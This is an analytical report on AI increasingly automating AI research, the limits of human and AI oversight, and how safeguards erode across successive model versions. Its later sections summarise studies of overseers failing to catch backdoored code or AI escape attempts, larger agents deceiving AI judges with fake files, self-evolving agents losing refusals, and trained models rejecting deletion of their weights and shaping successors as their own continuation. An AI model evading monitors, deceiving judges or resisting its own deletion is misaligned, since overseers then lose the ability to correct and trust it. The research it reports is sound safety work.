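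Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause has raised doubts about its motives. Nolan notes that the call came about a week after the company filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, and that some observers suspected hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to slow its rivals, which the company denies. Such doubts are a reason to let someone other than the developers decide when to start, though they don't show that a pause would be wrong. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably judge the safety case of every frontier developer, including its own.

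## How much of AI research AI now does

Whether developers can still choose not to start recursive self-improvement depends on how much AI research they have already handed over to AI. As of the end of 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and runs many of the experiments, while people set the main research directions and decide whether to train and release a model.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, provide a useful way to divide up the work. Their report covers a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It arranges the tasks of AI research on a ladder, roughly in order of how hard they seem to automate:

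1. software and hardware engineering;
2. conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing data;
3. ideation, such as proposing experiments and working out what the results mean;
4. strategy and leadership, such as setting priorities.

At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the first rung, especially coding. One researcher there said a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours on well-chosen tasks. An employee of a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models. Since then, AI has taken over much of the second rung and begun to contribute to the third.

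### Writing code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be slightly low, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote.

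In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

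When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even if the fourfold estimate is correct, AI may advance less than four times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes up half the time of a research project, making coding eight times as fast would cut the project to 56 percent of its former time, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

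### Running experiments and watching over training

AI has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The test is useful for comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same code.

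Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied this kind of optimisation to a real training system. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The loop was recursive in a modest sense, because a Gemini-based system had improved the training of later Gemini models. But a 1 percent saving gives the next model very little extra ability to find further savings, and people had chosen both the program and the measure of success.

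At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

Agents also do much of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

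### How often agents succeed without help

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published more detailed figures in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them. The table combines both sets of figures.

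| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed without human help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without human help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use by the median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Success also varied with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

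OpenAI's September analysis used tasks that researchers had actually given to agents, rather than test questions. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It used an updated method for the November comparison.

The success rates therefore apply to the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not to AI research as a whole. If researchers mostly keep for themselves the work agents do badly, agents would succeed less often on a random sample of research tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The success rate would rise even with unchanged models if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, and it would hide some of the progress if they delegated harder tasks as the models improved. OpenAI acknowledges that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

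An agent's success rate is also lower if only tasks completed without human help count. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI model judged those sessions too, and counted one as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The companies sort their tasks differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better.

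The spending figures value agents' work at OpenAI's list prices. Median use rose by 62 percent between September and October, but a switch to more expensive models can raise the value without any increase in useful work. Running time has a similar weakness, because five agents that spend a day on the same mistaken idea add five or more workdays of agent time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, much of it from agents running side by side and from the subagents they launch.

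By November the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest researchers find the agents useful and don't just leave them running.

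### Choosing what to try next

AI plays a smaller role in deciding what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output rose in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. The analysis counted tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, which probably understates the importance of planning. A decision to abandon a research programme may take one sentence, while the code for a routine experiment takes thousands of lines.

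Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The test had four steps:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course for a while.
2. It showed a model only the work up to that moment.
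3. It asked the model what to do next.
4. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could move the 64 percent figure by about 8 percentage points either way.

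The test behind the 64 percent figure included only moments when a person had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Neither sample is representative, because one covers researchers' poor decisions and the other their good ones. How a model would do over a whole project depends on how common each kind is. If both rates applied to the same model, and every decision belonged to one group or the other, the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than about 68 percent of the researcher's decisions were poor. A random sample of decisions would give a better answer. The results do support using AI for a second opinion when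 a project seems to be going wrong, provided that someone can recognise such moments without hindsight.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, provides a broader measure. It reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August (also reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In February it had led less than 1 percent. The index weights tasks by the human working time involved, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person still provides the goal. The 26 percent is compatible with Claude writing more than 80 percent of the code, because an agent can write every line of a program that somebody else designed.

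AI may be beginning to supply ideas as well. According to The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's November report, the people OpenAI interviewed said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the early training of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

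These are recollections from interviews, and "helped to generate" could describe anything from a useful suggestion to most of the work. But the insights went into a model that OpenAI released, so they are more direct evidence of AI contributing to a successor than any test score. Agents had also proposed their own experiments in Anthropic's automated safety research of April 2026.

### Whether the whole process has become faster

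*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment, conducted between August and October 2026, in which a small METR team tried to measure the combined effect of all this at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, data on computing power and staffing, and internal results for released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

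The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, or roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also had no comparison group, because nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI. AI does best on tasks with clear answers, so progress on them may be faster than progress on research problems that are harder to define.

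Better tests could narrow the uncertainty, but models are becoming too capable for the existing ones to measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' AI research abilities were also becoming harder to measure. The problem is worst near the top of the CSET ladder. When Toner and colleagues published their report in January, they knew of no benchmarks for ideation or for strategy and leadership.

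What a doubling implies for the future is a matter of dispute. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could develop:

- **Explosion.** Each gain in productivity speeds up the next, and people's share of the work falls towards zero.
- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but further advances become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI takes over coding and experiments but not the choice of research programmes, which then limits the overall pace.
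- **Expanding pie.** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if it is very fast.

The evidence from 2026 fits the early stages of all four, but it weakens the simplest version of the third, in which AI never contributes to ideas, because Codex apparently has. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. The extrapolation starts from a single doubling, and a bottleneck in choosing research directions might not show up until AI has done most of the other work.

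Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument soon. People who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify and check, while those who expect an explosion can say that the remaining weaknesses are faults in the tools that developers will soon fix.

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger found a similar split when they interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies, who had seen more of the internal systems but also worked for organisations that were betting on automation. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding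 and research for internal use.

### What people decide and what they review

People at both companies still choose the main research goals, and at OpenAI they also judge which ideas and results to pursue. People also decide what an automated agent should optimise and what counts as success, so AlphaEvolve could not have chosen to make Gemini more honest instead of faster to train.

Within a project, people increasingly review decisions that an agent has already made. The agent chooses how to write the code, which settings to test and how to diagnose a failure, and a person sees the result. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, chose and ran tests to check the repair, and then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it.

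People decide whether to approve a new model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it would let an AI system make that decision. But much of the evidence they use comes from AI. Toner and colleagues report that developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade answers. OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index of Claude's share of research also rely partly on AI judgements. An executive may therefore have full authority to reject a new model but still depend on earlier models to know whether there is a reason to reject it.

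## Whether supervision can keep pace

An executive with the authority to reject a new model also needs time to examine the evidence. That time could run short if AI speeds up research while people read and think at the same pace.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In the paper's sense, people have oversight to the extent that they understand the research and use that understanding to control it. Automation widens the gap when agents produce more code and experiments to check, when each decision leads to a bigger jump in capability, or when researchers lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records than people do and AI tools can take over some of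 the checking. Researchers could use the time that automation saves them to do more review, but they could also use it to make models more capable, which would widen the gap again.

### How fast automated research could go

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that fully automated AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms and data faster and faster without additional chips. Davidson and Houlden then modelled the speed and size of such an explosion for Forethought, a nonprofit research group, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

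Much depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The value of *r* then determines what happens next:

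- If *r* is 1, each doubling needs twice as much new research as the one before. A workforce twice the size supplies it in the same time, so the pace stays constant.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling needs less than twice as much new research, so it takes less time than the one before.
- If *r* is below 1, each doubling needs more than twice as much, and progress slows down.

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, a simple version of the model gives these times for later ones:

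| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 25 days |

A safety team that needed three months to assess each doubling could keep up through the seventh doubling if *r* were 1.2, but would fall behind at the third if *r* were 3.6. The full model is less extreme in both directions because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. It also includes a limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden guess that an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten years into that time. But their range for *r* includes values above and below 1, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would speed up at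 all.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

The usual objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used before, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, better ideas and more careful experiments can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion happens if *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, the shortage holds research back however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case even a constant number of human researchers could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly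 implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests computing power can replace labour quite easily.

But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of a frontier model became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

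Neither result is reliable enough to settle the matter. The first uses better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second assumes that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a figure that comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Both results are based on only 27 observations, all from before AI did much of the research.

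The answer may depend on how well small experiments predict what happens at full scale. If runs a thousandth of the size are informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate from small experiments as fixed, but automated researchers might get better at it.

Scarce computing power would also give people a natural point of control. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* notes that someone would still have to divide that computing power among research directions, and that this process is full of internal politics and looks much harder to automate than coding.

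### Forecasts in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI's persistence and breadth of knowledge will be even more valuable in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter. However, a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method may take a great many chips, which weakens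 the comparison. Patel's forecast therefore depends partly on the question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent because he sees too little evidence for such a powerful feedback loop. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an explosion in that period above 50 percent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

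The two agreed that even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan. If a company waits for the forecasters to agree and Kokotajlo is right, its reviewers could fall behind before it finds out.

### What human review costs

Amdahl's law shows how much speed a developer gives up by keeping people involved. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, including 5 days of review that they continue to do themselves. If AI does the other 95 days of work 100 times as fast, its share takes 0.95 days and the whole project takes 5.95 days, about 17 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the review would still take 5 days, so the project could never be more than 20 times as fast.

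A developer could therefore keep a fixed amount of human review and still do up to 20 years' worth of research in a year. This review would cap the pace of improvement without stopping it, so restraint and progress conflict less than they first appeared to.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers one explanation. In its growth model, research tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. Better AI makes research cheaper and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If a developer prevents that share from shrinking, human labour limits output, however efficient the AI becomes. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, which could lower that limit.

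These calculations assume that each project takes the same time to review. If the work becomes harder to follow and review takes 10 days instead of 5, the ceiling falls from 20 to 10. Agents can also keep working while they wait for an answer. If they finish 20 projects a week and reviewers can handle 15, 260 projects will be waiting after a year, which is more than 17 weeks of work for the reviewers. The developer then has to slow the agents down, add reviewers or let some projects through with less scrutiny.

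### Pressure on the reviewers

As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of a project's time. In the example, its share rises from 5 percent in the original project to 84 percent in the accelerated one. Making the AI infinitely fast would then save less than a day, while halving the review would save two and a half days. A company in a close race would therefore have a strong reason to cut its reviewers' time when they had the most to check.

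Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, an early sign of this pressure. Employees working with its models also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Merged code has increased eightfold, so an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share at the same speed. One employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

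The problem extends beyond AI companies. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. According to Woodruff, the study supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

The Anthropic team behind Claude Code has responded by deliberately limiting human review. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), changes go through several layers of automated checks and AI review, and the need for human approval depends on the risk. This process can be very thorough. InfoQ's *Anthropic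 Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and also reports that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the team's code.

Incidents and reversals are sensible measures for a software product, but they include only faults that somebody notices. An update that made a successor slightly more likely to hide its mistakes might cause no incident for months. The amount of human review that keeps a coding tool working could therefore be too little for containment.

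Adding more approval requests doesn't necessarily help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests, and approve them by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 US workers, which found that managing several AI agents caused acute mental fatigue.

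*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets more tired with every request. An automatic guard lets dangerous actions through if it refers too few to the reviewer, but if it refers too many, the tired reviewer approves dangerous ones. The safest policy in the model is to refer only some actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data on real people, so a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

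### Weaker systems checking stronger ones

AI reviewers don't get tired, but a developer who wants to rely on them needs assurance that a trusted system can check a more capable one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with four games in which one language model tries to get past another acting as overseer. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of winning a game.

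They then estimated how often all the checks would succeed in a chain like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe, where each approved system helps check its successor. The table shows the results when the final system is 400 points above the original overseer in general ability and the chain has the number of steps that makes success most likely.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
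|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AI systems argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

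Engels and colleagues projected these figures from trends across individual games and did not run the full chains. They also told the models to deceive, used simplified tasks, and assumed that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real AI research, but they do show that checking in small steps does not guarantee success.

How well supervision keeps pace depends heavily on the task. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped overseers but gave their opponents little advantage. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from it than overseers did, but the stronger models were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. Developers may be able to improve their chances by choosing forms of review in which greater capability helps the overseer more than the system under review.

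The faster new models arrive, the sooner control is likely to be lost, even if each check remains as reliable as before. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control lasts if a single failure is permanent. With a 10 percent chance of failure at each new model, the chance of still being in control falls to about half after six or seven models. That takes more than three years if a new model arrives every six months, but less than seven months if one arrives every month.

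*FormalJudge* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of whether AI judges could recognise deception by AI agents. The agents and judges were Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The judges became less accurate as the agents grew, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. Smaller judges did notably worse than larger ones. A method based on formal verification outperformed ordinary AI judges by the most when the agents were largest. This supports using proofs wherever developers can specify the property they need.

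### Approval that could change the outcome

A person's approval can satisfy a procedure without restraining anything. For it to matter, the reviewer must be able to tell a bad update from a good one, have enough time to do so, and have the power to stop the update even when that would delay an expensive training run.

The European Union's AI Act contains part of this idea. As *The CASE Framework* (2026) explains, Article 14 requires the people who oversee certain AI systems to be able to interpret what a system does, intervene and override it. The framework proposes that companies compare the range of behaviour their agents can produce with what their overseers can handle, and block deployment if the overseers fall short. Both are hard to quantify, but stopping when there are too few reviewers is sounder than assuming that they will cope.

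Approval records alone can't show whether review works. If one update in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99 percent of the time. A developer could learn more by secretly planting harmless copies of known bad updates among the real ones. If reviewers rejected 2 percent of the planted updates and 2 percent of the good ones, their approval would carry no information. If they rejected 60 percent of the planted updates and still only 2 percent of the good ones, their approval would carry a good deal of information, though 40 percent of the planted updates would still get through. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies look back at how effective their oversight has been, but rank this as the most laborious of their measures of oversight.

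Developers can also change what they ask people to approve. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve the decisions and rules that automatic checks enforce, instead of trying to judge every change. These decisions and rules are short and stable, and there are far fewer of them than there are changes. The paper argues that people should keep the authority to make such decisions even if an agent can predict the consequences better, and that this authority should become easier to use.

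Reviewing the rules that govern changes would be a better use of people's limited attention than glancing at thousands of changes. For example, people could reject a rule that lets agents edit their own monitoring software, and they wouldn't have to read every edit the rule would permit. They would still depend on the automatic checks to apply their decisions correctly.

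## Whether safeguards pass from one version to the next

A reviewer who catches every obviously bad update can still miss a slow loss of safety, because each version may be only slightly worse than the last. In recursive self-improvement, a fault in one version can also affect how the next is made. A model may write training data for its successor, grade the successor's answers and write the code that tests it. The model can do harm this way even without a hidden aim. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of error, it may leave that error in the training data and overlook it again when grading.

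Selection can speed up the loss. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one proposed update leads to harmful actions 10 percent of the time and another 30 percent. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 20 percent. If the riskier update scores better on the task, a gate based only on task scores will always select it, and the rate rises to 30 percent. Safety tests don't automatically solve this. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), simulated models that do better in alignment tests contribute more to the next generation. This favours anything that raises the test score, including traits that only look good in tests.

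A model could also make its successor resemble itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models to hold particular ideas of what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each idea expressed no preferences or intentions, but models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Some of the trained models also tended to build a successor as their own continuation when given control over it. The models made these choices in written scenarios, not in real training runs. But a successor built this way could inherit its predecessor's faults along with its safeguards.

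### Fifty versions of one safeguard

Suppose each update has a 99 percent chance of leaving a safeguard intact, independently of the others, and nobody repairs the safeguard if it is lost. The safeguard then has about a 60 percent chance of lasting through 50 updates and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting through 500.

Now suppose developers test every version before using it and fully restore the safeguard whenever the test shows it is missing. If the test misses the loss in one version, it may still catch the loss in the next.

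| Chance that the test detects a missing safeguard | Chance that all 50 versions go into use with the safeguard | Chance that version 50 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 92% |
| 50% | 78% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

Even a poor test greatly improves the odds that version 50 is safe, because each version brings another chance to catch a problem. The test is much less effective at keeping every unsafe version out of use. This limitation matters most if a single unsafe version could do irreversible harm or weaken the tests for its successors.

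Repeating a test doesn't help with losses that it can never detect. Moser and colleagues showed that such losses are possible with a series of updates that pass every test while the system gets worse. If one loss in five is of this kind, about 10 percent of chains will lose the safeguard for good within 50 versions and about 63 percent within 500, however well the test detects the rest.

The 99 percent figure is only an illustration, and the true figure could vary between safeguards. Ordinary product releases give some idea of how much safety can change between versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared earlier and later models from four families. Attacks succeeded 8 percent more often overall on the later GPT models and 10 percent more often on the later Claude models, but 7 percent less often on Pixtral and 5 percent less often on Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume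 that a new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### What happened when agents changed themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improved in four ways: by retraining their model, storing memories, making or importing tools, and reorganising the steps of their work. It found safety problems in all four.

One coding agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful coding requests before it stored lessons from three rounds of programming tasks and 54.4 percent afterwards, although its weights had not changed. Another system's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent over 20 rounds of improving its workflow. The new workflow, which looked harmless, only generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage.

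Safeguards could be lost gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues retrained two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined steadily. A customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved stably for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. Occasional tests could reveal a steady decline early, but a sudden change just after a test could go unnoticed until the next one.

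Shao and colleagues also tried simple repairs, which improved safety but did not fully restore it. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Additional safety training raised one retrained model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to only 62.75 percent. The table of 50 versions assumes complete repair, so by this evidence it is too optimistic.

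However, these agents changed themselves to do better at their tasks, without any safety test to block harmful changes. The experiments show how much safety an agent can lose when the gate doesn't test for safety, but they don't show that a gate with good safety tests would fail.

An experiment from October 2026 produced an even larger loss from training data that looked safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used a method in which a model learns from its own answers:

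1. The model answers a prompt together with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent".
2. Training adjusts the model so that it gives similar answers without the cue.
3. The adjusted model provides the answers for the next round.

The 20 training prompts were harmful, but the models initially refused them or answered safely, and the cue alone didn't make the models more willing to help. After repeated rounds, Phi-4 complied with 94 percent of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark, up from 26 percent, and Qwen3 with 97 percent, up from 31 percent. Both models had 14 billion parameters. A cue that told the model not to help produced no such rise. Random harmless prompts didn't cause the problem either, but specially selected ones did. In tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the effect was worse in larger models.

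The models kept their abilities in mathematics and following instructions, so a gate that measured only those would have missed the change. Repeating the safety benchmark every few rounds would have caught it easily.

The headline figures probably overstate how dangerous the models were. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results from the stage of training at which each model did worst on safety. A model can also comply with a request without giving a harmful answer. After training on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83 percent of requests on one benchmark but scored only 24 percent on another that graded how harmful its answers were.

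### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer might try to prevent inheritance by inspecting everything that one model writes for the next. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it, which they called "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same design:

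1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Sometimes the student picks up the preference. One student, a Qwen model, named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4 percent with Qwen's default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and in 97.9 percent with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

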